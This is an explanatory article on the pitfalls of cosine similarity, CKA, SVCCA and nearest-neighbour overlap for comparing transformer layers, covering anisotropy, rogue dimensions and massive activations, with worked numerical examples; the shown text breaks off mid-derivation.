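# Pitfalls of distance and similarity metrics for comparing transformer layers

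## What does it mean for two transformer layers to be similar?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It turns text into a sequence of vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen, each of which changes the vectors. Researchers usually measure how much changes between two layers with a single number. The common choices are cosine similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and the overlap between sets of nearest neighbours. Researchers use these numbers to infer where in the stack a model's representation of its input stops changing, which layers they could delete, and at which layer they should read out information or intervene. These inferences are less reliable than they look, because two measures can give opposite results for the same pair of layers,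 and a single oversized coordinate can produce a score close to 1. Some of the problems are technical, but others arise because different papers use "similar" to mean different things.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one. In a large model, d is several thousand. Every layer then turns each token's vector into a new vector of the same size, called that token's hidden state at that layer.

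A layer does not build the new vector from scratch. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the update for the standard design:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both only add to the vector, so the whole contribution of layer l is the difference between h at l+1 and h at l. A hidden state is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Neighbouring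 hidden states therefore share nearly all their terms, which makes them score as more similar on any test, whatever the layers compute.

The "Norm" in the formula provides the best argument for comparing layers by angle. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, about 3.54, and the division gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the method, proves in general that the result does not depend on the vector's length. An attention or MLP block therefore receives the direction of the hidden state but almost no information about its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out.

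Length still has an indirect effect, because a block adds its output to the unnormalised stream. The longer the stream's vector, the less adding a given output changes the vector's direction. Csordás and colleagues found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grows rapidly with depth, while the layers' outputs grow more slowly.

Some new models carry several parallel streams per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one that mixes them at each layer with a constrained matrix. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. For a multi-stream model, "the hidden state at layer 20" needs a definition before it can be compared.

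### Following one token, or comparing the inputs with each other

One way to compare two layers is to follow a single token and ask how far its vector has moved. Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between the two vectors, measures the movement directly. Cosine similarity measures only the change of direction:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers who study deleting layers commonly score each layer by taking 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over all tokens in a sample of texts (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*). They treat the layers with the lowest scores as the least relevant.

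Following a token in this way makes sense only if coordinate 17 at one layer corresponds to coordinate 17 at the other. This is a fair assumption within one transformer, since all layers add to the same residual stream, but it fails between two separately trained models, whose vectors may not even have the same number of coordinates.

The other way to compare layers is to look at how the inputs relate to one another, rather than how a token moves between layers. A researcher runs n texts through the model and keeps one hidden state per text at each layer, for instance that of the last token. These states form the rows of the layer's n × d representation matrix. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) propose measuring how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer, then comparing the two resulting tables. Their measure, CKA,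 is the cosine between the two layers' tables of dot products after centring. SVCCA keeps each layer's main directions of variance and measures how well the two sets correlate after linear maps. Mutual kNN finds each input's k nearest neighbours at both layers and calculates the average fraction that the layers share.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) give an example of this second kind of comparison in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. At each layer, they found the ten nearest neighbours of an article on ice climbing among 2,048 web texts. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which a different company trained independently, shared seven. Many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the shared geometry may reflect something superficial. One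 text is weak evidence, but across 24 models, neighbours also differed between depths of one model and were similar at corresponding depths of different models.

### What a measure ignores

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure as invariant to a set of transformations if applying any of them to either representation matrix leaves the score unchanged. Four kinds of transformation matter most here. Each applies the same change to every input's representation at one layer and leaves the other layer alone.

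| Change at one layer | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs | Measures whose score stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: add one fixed vector to every input | Unchanged | Change | CKA, SVCCA, mutual kNN with Euclidean distance |
| Scaling: multiply everything by one positive number | All grow or shrink by that factor | Unchanged | Same-token cosine, CKA, SVCCA, mutual kNN |
| Rotation or reflection | Unchanged | Unchanged | CKA, SVCCA, mutual kNN |
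| Any invertible linear map, including uneven stretching | Change | Change | SVCCA, provided the directions it keeps span the same space |

The Euclidean distance between a token's old and new vectors appears nowhere in the last column, since each of these changes alters it.

Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. SVCCA was designed to be invariant to every invertible linear map, because multiplying a layer's output by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A leaves the network's function unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training does not treat all such maps alike, and that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variance. A measure that ignores uneven stretching misses this similarity, so they favor invariance only to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. In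 *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) make the choice explicit. They fix the set of permitted alignments, apply the one that brings the two representations closest together, and measure the remaining distance.

Much of this debate concerns separately trained networks, where the order and orientation of the coordinates are arbitrary. Within one transformer, however, if a single layer rotates the residual stream, the later layers receive a different input but keep the same weights. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream together with all the matrices that interact with it and leave the model's behaviour intact, but that rotates every layer at once, so the cosine between a token's vectors at two layers does not change either. Klabunde and colleagues give an extreme case at the output, where a measure that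 ignores the order of coordinates would count two predictions as equivalent even if each puts 100% on a different class. Ignoring rotation between the layers of one model is defensible for some questions, but it hides differences that can matter to the model.

### Two small examples

Suppose a layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that three inputs at (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4) move to (0, 3), (−4, 0) and (−4, 3). The cosine between each old vector and its new one is 0, the same value that unrelated directions would give. But the rotation leaves the distances between the three vectors unchanged at 5, 4 and 3. CKA and mutual kNN compare how the inputs relate to one another, so both give a perfect score of 1.

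The reverse case is more dangerous in practice. Suppose we have four inputs: an English question, an English statement, a French question and a French statement. At one layer the first coordinate encodes the language, and at the next it encodes the sentence type. The second coordinate is 100 for every input at both layers.

| Input | First layer | Next layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question | (1, 100) | (1, 100) | 1 |
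| English statement | (1, 100) | (−1, 100) | 0.9998 |
| French question | (−1, 100) | (1, 100) | 0.9998 |
| French statement | (−1, 100) | (−1, 100) | 1 |

The average cosine is 0.9999, so a pruning method that relied on it would rank this layer among the first to remove. But the layer has completely regrouped the inputs. Each input's nearest neighbour is the one in the same language at the first layer and the one of the same sentence type at the next, so mutual kNN with k = 1 is 0. CKA is also 0.

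The constant coordinate alone causes this problem, and subtracting the mean over the four inputs at each layer removes it. The cosines become 1, −1, −1 and 1, with an average of 0. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, centre their vectors this way before computing cosines. In DeiT-S, a small transformer for images, they found that same-input cosine and CKA follow the same trend across depth, and concluded that residual connections leave little rotation between layers. This is good evidence that cases like the rotation example are uncommon, at least in such a model. It does not justify using cosines on raw vectors, and the pruning score that Hinostroza and colleagues write out has no centring step.

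### Three senses of "stabilise"

Knowing where representations stabilise, meaning where they stop changing with depth, would help with pruning, early exit, probing and steering. Pruning removes layers to reduce the compute a model needs, and *SimDiff* (2026) calls cosine distance a widely accepted standard for choosing which layers to remove. Early exit stops the computation for a token partway up the stack once the prediction looks settled. Probing trains a simple classifier on the hidden states of one layer to find out what information they contain. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour, and *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. To find where representations stabilise, though, we have to specify which kind of change we mean.

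Similarity may mean that each token's vector points in nearly the same direction in both layers. This definition still needs a reference layer, because small changes in direction can add up. A cosine of 0.98 between neighbouring layers corresponds to a turn of about 11.5 degrees, and eight such turns in the same direction rotate the vector by more than a right angle. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu found a similar pattern in the ImageNet version of DeiT-S, where similarity was highest between nearby layers and features were almost orthogonal when the layers were far apart.

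Two layers may instead be similar in the geometry among inputs, meaning which texts lie close to which. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) scored how much neighbour sets overlap between adjacent layers in 31 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary language models, the overlap was 0.12 higher in the last third of the layers than in the first, so neighbourhoods become more stable with depth. In embedding models built on encoders, which read text in both directions, the difference was only 0.015. They also warn that an overall similarity score can be much the same for three separate changes: the main directions rotating, neighbours reshuffling, and the organisation becoming more like the final layer's.

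Two layers can also be compared by the model's prediction at each one. Researchers can apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a hidden state from any layer and see which next token ranks highest, a technique known as the logit lens. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) defines the saturation layer as the point after which the top-ranked token never changes. In one of its examples, the top-ranked token, "toy", is fixed from layer 44, and the second-ranked token, "ball", from layer 45. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses essentially the same definition under the name "settling layer".

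Early exit depends on the prediction, but similarity of hidden states is often used as a proxy for it. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured hidden states and predictions separately and describe similarity to the final hidden state as necessary for early exit but not sufficient. The four-input example shows why it is not sufficient. If the output depends on the sign of the first coordinate, the answer flips for two of the inputs even though the cosine is 0.9998. Similarity is probably not necessary either, since a vector can move a long way in directions that the output matrix hardly uses, which lowers the cosine without changing the predicted token.

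## Why do unrelated hidden states look alike under cosine similarity?

Two unrelated vectors should have a cosine near 0. For random directions in d dimensions, the products summed in the dot product are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, so the cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.036 for a small model with 768 dimensions and 0.016 for one with 4,096, so a cosine of 0.2 would be extremely unlikely in either. Yet the hidden states of two tokens picked at random from different texts often have a cosine above 0.5, and in some layers above 0.99. A cosine of 0.9 may therefore indicate a close relationship in one layer and none in another.

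*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gave one of the first accounts of the problem. It reports the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words from different contexts in each layer of two early transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and an older recurrent network, ELMo. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine near 1. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average near 0. Researchers call this tendency of vectors to point in similar directions anisotropy, and often picture it as a narrow cone that contains all the vectors.

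To measure how much a word's vector depends on its context, Ethayarajh compared occurrences of the same word in different sentences. If those occurrences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words in the same layer average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than unrelated words, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that the word's vector barely changes. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from its scores. The adjusted similarity fell with depth in all three models, which suggested that upper layers build increasingly context-specific vectors.

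Subtracting an average is a fair correction only if the cosines of all pairs are inflated equally. Two years later, a coordinate-by-coordinate analysis showed that the inflation often differs between pairs.

### Splitting a cosine into coordinates

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the cosine is too:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum of terms, one for each coordinate of the hidden states. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, in every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine, compared with the 0.13% it would supply if all coordinates contributed equally.

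They then tested whether the same coordinates also determine which pairs score higher than others. They computed each pair's cosine with and without its largest contributor, then took the squared correlation (r²) between the two sets of scores. An r² near 1 means that the other 767 coordinates produce much the same pattern of scores on their own, while an r² near 0 means that the pattern came from the removed coordinate.

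| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | r² without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |

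In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, a cosine over 768 coordinates in effect compares just one number. No single coordinate dominates GPT-2's layer 11, but three together do, with about 27% each, and removing all three lowers r² to 0.352. Timkey and van Schijndel named such coordinates rogue dimensions. With the top five removed, the mean cosine stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model.

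Larger models can have the same problem. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) averaged the token vectors of each sentence in XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.92 in layer 8, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of that. In the output layer of multilingual BERT, by contrast, the mean cosine was 0.61 and the biggest coordinate contributed only 0.03. The vectors there also share a direction, but it is spread across hundreds of coordinates, so deleting a few would do little to lower the cosine.

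### A large mean is a different problem from a large variance

The largest coordinate in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180. The other 767 have values near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.77. For two unrelated tokens with these values, the 767 small products mostly cancel, which leaves a dot product of about 180² = 32,400. The squared length of each vector is 32,400 plus 767 × 0.77², or about 32,855. The cosine is

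$$\frac{32{,}400}{32{,}855} \approx 0.986$$

The measured average for this layer was lower, 0.884, so the real values must vary more from token to token than in this sketch.

If the coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the damage would be mild. If two tokens have cosine c on the other 767 coordinates, and those parts of the vectors are equally long, their full cosine is 0.986 + 0.014c. Every score then lies between 0.972 and 1, but pairs with a higher c still score higher.

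If the coordinate is instead 130 for half the tokens and 230 for the other half, its mean is still 180. The table gives the expected cosine for pairs of tokens that are unrelated on the other 767 coordinates. Centring subtracts each coordinate's mean over the sample, and standardising also divides by its standard deviation.

| Values of the large coordinate | Raw cosine | After centring | After standardising |
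|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and 130 | 0.974 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| 130 and 230 | 0.983 | −0.85 | −0.001 |
| 230 and 230 | 0.991 | 0.85 | 0.001 |

The raw scores are all close to 1, and their order depends almost entirely on the large coordinate, since the other 767 typically change a score by 0.001 or less. Centring lowers the average over all pairs to 0, so the layer would pass the usual test for anisotropy. But the large coordinate's dominance is now more visible, because two tokens score 0.85 if they fall on the same side of its mean and −0.85 if they don't. Only dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the large one down to the scale of the others. A low average over random pairs therefore doesn't prove that a cosine reflects the whole vector.

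Timkey and van Schijndel found that a coordinate supplying most of the mean cosine similarity may or may not control how similarity varies between pairs of hidden states. In XLNet's layer 5, one coordinate supplied 70% of the mean cosine, but similarities computed without it still had an r² of 0.903 with the originals, as expected if the coordinate were nearly constant. In BERT's layer 5, one coordinate supplied 81%, and the r² without it was only 0.383. A constant coordinate doesn't affect Euclidean distance, but high-variance coordinates can dominate it. In GPT-2's layer 9, distances computed without the three highest-variance coordinates had an r² of 0.002 with the original distances.

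The varying coordinates tracked mundane properties of the text. Many took special values for full stops or for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, regardless of the words, compared with 0.623 between tokens in other positions.

When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's experiment with all 768 coordinates, occurrences of the same word in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet appeared no more alike than random words. After they removed five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer of all four models. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates had caused much of the apparent loss of word identity with depth. Ethayarajh's subtraction could not have revealed this, because it removes a layer's average inflation but does not change the variance.

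### Measurements on newer models

Newer models still have this problem. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs per layer in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, using the same sentences in ten languages. The mean exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model and reached 0.99 in several, including Qwen3 models.

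In four of the five model families, the average cosine between unrelated tokens rose quickly after the input, stayed high through most of the layers and dropped sharply in the last two. In GPT-2, it peaked in the last layer. A researcher comparing raw cosines between middle and final layers could therefore find unrelated tokens moving apart in Qwen3 and closer together in GPT-2, before considering what the layers represent.

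Holmström and colleagues also counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) a layer needs to cover 98% of its variance. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 coordinates and are equally anisotropic, with a mean cosine of 0.99, but OPT needed 3,477 components while Qwen3 needed 2, the minimum that the procedure allows. Since this count uses centred data, the high cosines in OPT must come mainly from a shared offset, around which the hidden states vary in many directions. In Qwen3, almost all the variation between tokens runs along two directions. This could be caused by a rogue dimension or by massive activations, the extreme values that a few tokens take in a few coordinates.

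The directions with the most variance can carry little useful information. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a token's language from different parts of its hidden state. In the middle layers of Qwen3, a classifier given only the highest-variance directions performed at chance, about 10%. A classifier given only the remaining directions, which held at most 2% of the variance, was right 96 to 99% of the time. Any similarity measure that weights directions by their variance would therefore largely miss differences in language.

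Their check on centring agrees with the arithmetic for a constant coordinate. They ranked each token's nearest neighbours by cosine and scored how thoroughly languages mixed among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean changed the models' scores by 0.003 on average. The offset had raised the cosines but had little effect on which tokens were closest.

Reporting the offset separately would help. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports it as the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For vectors of equal length, this ratio is essentially the square root of the mean random cosine, so a mean cosine of 0.81 corresponds to a ratio of 0.9. This relationship can fail when lengths differ, because a few long vectors strongly affect the average vector but count no more than others in the mean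 cosine. A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a huge variance does not show up in either number.

### Which corrections work?

Timkey and van Schijndel compared centring and standardising with two other remedies:

- **All-but-the-top** subtracts the mean and then deletes the largest principal components, seven of them in this test. It can remove a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates, which standardising cannot do.
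- **Rank correlation** replaces the numbers in each vector by their ranks. A value of 180 becomes rank 768, just one above the next largest. It needs no statistics from a sample of texts.

To judge the remedies, they used 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and checked how well the cosines agreed with the human ratings at each layer. Standardising did best overall and improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in all layers of all models, though often by less. Centring helped substantially in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance. All-but-the-top also did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and its success depended heavily on how many components they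 deleted.

After standardisation, the late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. Earlier studies had reported that word meaning degrades towards the output. On this evidence, the late layers still encoded word meaning, but raw cosine similarity obscured it.

Deleting one coordinate is sometimes enough to make cosine similarity useful. Hämmerl and colleagues used XLM-R to search for a sentence's translation among candidates in another language. The raw cosines hardly separated the correct translation from the others, but it stood out clearly once they removed coordinate 588. They also tested a version of XLM-R that its developers had trained further to produce good sentence vectors. The mean cosine between random pairs was 0.35 for this version, against 0.92 for the original, and further correction brought little or no improvement.

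All of these remedies bring their own biases. Standardising gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, which may amplify noise. The means and standard deviations also depend on the texts used to compute them. In multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.49 between English sentences and 0.69 between Swahili ones, so a correction fitted on English may leave an offset in other languages. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity is a narrow test of these corrections because it favours those that bring out word meaning, while a hidden state also has to carry the information used to predict the next token.

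### Do rogue dimensions matter to the model?

Whether shrinking a rogue dimension is right depends partly on how much the model uses it. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine.

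Later work found a larger role for these outlier dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight newer models. Each model had between 4 and 38 coordinates whose typical size over 50,000 texts fell in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Zeroing all of these together cut next-word prediction accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

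In most of the models, these coordinates push predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model's most frequent prediction was "the". The other coordinates normally offset this push when a rarer word fits better. Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so a raw cosine between the last layer and a middle one compares vectors with different sets of oversized coordinates.

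Two models, Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, behaved as Timkey and van Schijndel would have predicted, losing 0.4 and 0.2 points of accuracy respectively. OPT's four outlier coordinates are the most extreme in the study relative to the rest of the layer, but their effects on the scores of candidate tokens appear to cancel. The output matrix computes each token's score by multiplying every coordinate by a weight and summing the products, so a coordinate's size alone, which is what enters the cosine, is a poor guide to its influence on the prediction. The two studies also differ in method, and zeroing one coordinate at a time can miss an effect that several produce together.

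Rogue dimensions can also encode task-specific information. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks. They then kept only the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each input by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%, a relative drop of 2.85%. In BERT, the relative drop was 16.33%. Fine-tuning may have encoded the answer in a coordinate that was already large, so the result does not show that the original GPT-2 stored anything useful there. But standardising the fine-tuned model's hidden states, which leaves that coordinate with 1/768 of the total weight, could hide the distinction the model learned to make.

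Standardised vectors are usually the better choice for testing whether two layers place related texts close together. No general correction works for testing whether a change between layers affects the output, because the relevant weights are those of the model's later computations.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

An early explanation was that rare tokens make hidden states look alike. Training lowers the score of every token that does not come next in the text. A rare token almost never comes next, so training keeps pushing its vector in much the same direction, which on this account shifts the whole space. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) supports a version of this view. It links the size of outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to token frequency in the training data, and attributes the outliers to the skew in those frequencies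 rather than to the transformer architecture.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) showed in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* that rare words cannot fully explain anisotropy. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no large vocabulary of rare tokens, yet they were at least as anisotropic as subword models. Transformers trained on speech or images can also be anisotropic. In three speech models, the mean cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Of four image transformers, two had clearly anisotropic layers, while MiT had none and ViT had low averages throughout.

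*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), an extended version of that paper, proposes a mechanism. Attention gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information flows between them. To focus on a few tokens, a model needs some dot products to be much larger than others. Godey and colleagues tracked these vectors while training a BERT model and found that the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. As they drifted, the dot products grew and attention became more focused. Adding one fixed vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block also made attention more focused.

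The mechanism is plausible, but "inherent" is a strong word for this evidence. The training analysis covers one run of one model and shows drift and focused attention developing together, but doesn't establish which causes which. Anisotropy also doesn't require self-attention. Ethayarajh found it in the contextual layers of ELMo, which has no self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree, between internal states for unrelated inputs in Mamba-130M, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent update.

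In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) identified a group of ordinary transformers, the large Pythia models, whose vectors are close to isotropic. They found that training had tuned the final normalisation layer towards isotropy, and that anisotropy did not develop during training in the way earlier theories had predicted. These models refute the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic, although Holmström and colleagues' 21 models suggest that most are. Anisotropy therefore has to be measured on the specific model, layer and texts being studied.

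## How do massive activations distort comparisons across depth?

Massive activations are usually far larger than the values in rogue dimensions, but they occur in only a few tokens, most often just the first one in the text, whereas a rogue dimension is oversized in most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gave the first account of them, defines a value as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values at one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. This model's massive activations all lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and they occur only in the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mixtral-8x7B, other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of" can have them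 too.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also searched the two LLaMA2 models for coordinates that are large across many tokens. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them had massive activations.

The two are still easy to confuse. Suppose a coordinate is 2,000 for the first token of a 100-token text and close to 0 for the rest. Its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 199, so it would look like a rogue dimension by either measure. Standardising would divide the coordinate by 199 for every token, which nearly erases any differences it encodes among the other 99 tokens.

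### How the spike enters and leaves the residual stream

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models, counting each layer as two blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the extreme values to the residual stream, and block 62 cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected coordinates, so the extreme values stay almost unchanged through most of the model.

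The MLP block that creates the spike works roughly like a squaring device. Its output in an affected coordinate is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where h is the token's normalised hidden state, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large constant. A token whose hidden state points along s gets an enormous output, and other tokens get hardly any. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

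The first token ends up pointing along s because of its position. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested each vocabulary item as the first token, and more than 98% of the items produced a spike in all seven models tested. Full stops and line breaks can also end up pointing along s because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

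*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) reports the same sudden jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. This model has no special start token, so a fixed start-token embedding cannot be the cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B instead build the spike in more than one stage. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with long vectors, and early layers shorten every vector except the first token's.

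Which coordinates are affected also depends partly on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds and found no overlap among their top three coordinates. A list of coordinates to remove from one model therefore can't be reused for another, even if both have the same architecture and training data.

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The weights in an attention head must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero even when no token holds useful information for that head. Normalisation turns the hidden states of spike tokens into nearly the same vector in every text, which makes these tokens a predictable target for the unneeded attention.

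### Why the first token hardly seems to change

Over 100 texts, the two massive values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507. Together they give the first token's vector a length of about 2,968. Suppose the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 1, which is generous given the median of 0.2. Those coordinates have a combined length of only 64. If two such vectors agree on the massive values and are unrelated in all other coordinates, their cosine is

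$$\frac{2{,}968^2}{2{,}968^2 + 64^2} \approx 0.9995$$

The first token's hidden state could therefore change in more than 4,000 coordinates between two layers, and the cosine similarity between the two states could still be 0.9995. The same calculation applies to the first tokens of two unrelated texts. The massive values vary from text to text, with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the mean in both coordinates, but if both values grow or shrink together, the vector's length changes but not its direction.

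Measurements match this arithmetic. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that spike tokens pointed in various directions before the block that creates the spike, but had cosines close to 1 with one another after it. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that the cosine between the first token's hidden states at two layers stays high even when the layers are far apart, unlike for tokens at positions 50 and 100. Massive activations could also explain the cosines above 0.99 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured between first tokens in GPT-2.

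Image models have a similar problem, but not at a fixed position. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, compared tokens from 64 images inside an MLP block of the vision model SigLIP. The tokens with the largest values had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 across images, against 0.26 for ordinary tokens. These outliers tend to occur in background patches, whose positions vary between images.

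A same-token cosine averaged over a long text weights every token equally, so one token has little effect on it. The average therefore barely reflects one of the largest changes in the model. When a layer adds the spike, the first token's cosine between input and output falls to nearly 0, but the average over 1,000 tokens falls by only about 0.001.

### One token can dominate the matrix of a whole text

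Measures that sum squared values are far more exposed. To see why, stack the hidden states of a single text's T tokens as the rows of a matrix X, and call the sum of all its squared entries its energy. The largest singular value of X, written σ₁, tells us how much of that energy lies along one direction: σ₁² is the most that any single direction can hold. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that

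$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

- M is the squared length of the first token's vector.
- R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens' vectors.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. It is the average of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a token and the first token, and longer vectors count for more in the average.

Along the first token's direction, the first token contributes M and the others contribute αR, for a total of M + αR. The largest total along any direction is σ₁², so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

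Take a text of 100 tokens in which the first token has length 2,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then M is 4,000,000 and R is 99 × 100 = 9,900. Even if the other tokens are all at right angles to the first, so that α = 0, the share of the energy in one direction is at least

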